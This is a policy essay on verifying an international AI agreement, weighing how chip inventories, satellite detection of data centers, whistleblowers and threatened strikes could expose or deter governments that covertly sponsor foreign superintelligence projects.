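Most proposals concentrate on chips because governments can find, restrict and count them more easily than algorithms or data, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). An agreement would have to monitor the chips that members declare, track new ones as they leave the factory, and find any that are hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how well each of these methods would work if a dangerous project needed fewer and fewer chips. They expect monitoring of declared chips to keep working, because inspectors can watch each site and, as a last resort, cut its power. They also expect tracking of new chips to keep working while so few companies can make them. The search for hidden data centers would fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

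New chips and declared data centers would therefore both be risky for a patron to use. The safest chips to lend would be ones it had kept out of the inventory from the start. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Using this data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

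That estimate is rough, and an inventory would start with some large gaps. For example, the difference between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is more than four times the size of a 300,000-chip loan.

Large data centers are much easier to find than individual chips. In one open-source study, a computer program searched satellite images and found every known site in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but none of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tried hard to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, nobody could rule out its existence.

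A loan of chips small enough to hide would not help much. The table applies the AI Futures Project's rule about compute and research speed to a recipient that already has 500,000 H100-equivalents and would need ten years without help.

| Chips lent | Time saved | Chance of hiding them at a single site |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 8 weeks | Fair, if the patron takes trouble to conceal them |
| 100,000 | About 16 months | Poor, but not zero |
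| 300,000 | About 3 years | Very poor |

The ratings in the last column are judgments based on Koopmanschap and Barten's findings. A patron could use several sites, but each would need its own staff and power supply, and discovering one could expose the rest. Either way, the recipient would run a bigger risk than the patron, since it would have 500,000 chips of its own to hide.

Catching a violation of the training limit would be harder than catching a serious attempt at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 H100s, which is near the limit of what satellites reliably detect, would take about 28 hours. But the model it produced would probably be no more dangerous than many that already exist, because developers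 had trained dozens of models above the training limit by mid-2025.

Better algorithms could make small sites more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 300,000 H100-equivalents today would take 100,000 next year and about 11,000 in three years. Inspectors who could easily find the chips a patron would have to lend today might miss the smaller number needed then. The draft bans research into better algorithms mainly for this reason, and inspectors' chances of finding a patron's chips depend on how well that ban works.

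Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each government honestly enforces the rules at home, and they don't model how the United States and China would check on each other. This leaves out the most important problem with patrons, which is that a patron is a government that breaks the rules it is supposed to enforce. A patron could give its inspectors false records or keep them away from a site, so other countries would need evidence that didn't come from its officials.

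Much of the equipment for these checks doesn't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules for AI data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data center that both sides trusted to run confidential checks. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the AI Futures Project's plan, about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare, and the equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion.

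Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that governments could do this in the roughly three years the plan allows. He points out that the plan's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. He also objects that the plan treats Taiwan and other third countries as side issues. This objection is especially relevant to state sponsors, because an agreement that worked perfectly between the United States and China could still miss a sponsor elsewhere.

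### Would someone talk?

People may be a better source than satellites for detecting a secret AI project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check for banned research, eight of them aimed at secret projects. Of those eight, Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to work best. The others include interviews with researchers, searches under international warrants, and sting operations against people willing to join a secret project or rent chips to one. The ranking is informal, based on Scher's judgment of costs and benefits rather than on trials.

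Whistleblowers would need protection and perhaps a reward. The MIRI draft would require members to offer asylum to informants and their families, which the nuclear treaty doesn't do. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues also hope that some people inside a secret AI project would report it because they were afraid of what they were building.

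A patron makes this kind of exposure more likely because more people have to know about the program. Suppose each person who knows about it has one chance in a thousand of reporting it each year. With 500 such people, the program has about an 8 percent chance of going unreported for five years. If the patron adds 200 more, the chance falls to 3 percent. Real people don't act so independently, and a government can frighten them or keep most of them from learning what the project is for. At Dimona, gossip exposed the reactor but not the plutonium plant, which few people knew about.

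Governments could also keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced work. David Luan, while running an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large compute budget. The draft would let inspectors interview such people and check where they work. If a patron lent several of them to a foreign program, governments might notice their absence. But tracking would work badly against a patron that trained its own people in secret, or whose best researchers had never worked for a well-known company.

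Automation weakens all of these methods. If AI systems can do the research, a covert program needs few people, so there are fewer to interview and fewer who might blow the whistle. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem because they would let a program run automated researchers where nobody could monitor them. A foreign sponsor would also reduce the risk of leaks by sending a capable model instead of experts, who might talk about the program.

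Some research would be almost impossible to detect. A study that Scher cites found that developers had used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the innovations in two major models. That much hardware fits in an office. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more hardware, though, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That might be right for companies and universities, but a law wouldn't deter researchers whose own government had told them to break it.

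### Would the risk of discovery deter a sponsor?

Some people think few governments would sponsor a forbidden AI program. In the debate over the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant argued that if the United States and China were worried enough to sign such a strict agreement, neither would want a covert project. He thought there was a more than 70 percent chance that spies would uncover one, and he expected other states to bomb it if it was discovered. He also doubted that a secretly built AI would quickly be decisive, because turning it into military power would take factories and robots that other countries would notice.

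Another participant replied that each side would gain by having a slightly more powerful AI than the agreement allowed. If the two governments were more afraid of AI, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain by secretly exceeding it. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement added that a government must fear AI more to refuse to cheat on a deal than to sign one. It might welcome a deal that restrains its rival, yet start a secret program once it suspects the rival has one.

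A government has more reason to cheat by running its own program than by sponsoring another government's. A sponsor takes on much of the risk, but the other government gets the model and may not share it. A government might also trust its own scientists to keep a dangerous system under control, but not a foreign team that it couldn't supervise.

The penalty for being caught matters as much as the chance of being caught. If discovery is 70 percent likely, sponsoring a program is worthwhile only if the benefit of success would be more than 2.3 times the harm to the sponsor from discovery. That risk could deter a sponsor that expected war, but not one that expected only complaints. The nuclear record gives sponsors little reason to expect worse than complaints. France and China both kept their place among the major powers after other governments learned of their nuclear help.

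Some strategists therefore want to make the punishment more certain. They argue that any state racing to build superintelligence endangers the others, so rivals will threaten to sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by destroying its data centers. If the threat is believable, no government will want to host such a project. The MIRI draft agreement includes a version of this threat. Members could take "necessary and proportionate" action, including military strikes, against a country inside or outside the agreement, normally after trying sanctions. The violations that could justify a strike include helping with prohibited research, which seems broad enough to cover a patron as well as a recipient.

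The threat of a strike would be most believable against a weak host, as Syria was in 2007. The United States decided against attacking China's nuclear plants in 1964, even though China had no bomb yet. Threatening to strike a data center in the United States or China today would risk nuclear war. A cyberattack is less dangerous, but it might only delay a project, as Stuxnet did in Iran.

Who risks attack would then depend on where the chips are. If a powerful patron let the recipient use its data centers remotely, an attacker would have to strike the patron's territory, which few governments would risk. If the patron shipped the chips instead, the recipient would be the target, and the patron might lose only the hardware. A weak state would therefore have good reason to insist on remote access, even though the patron could end that access at any time.
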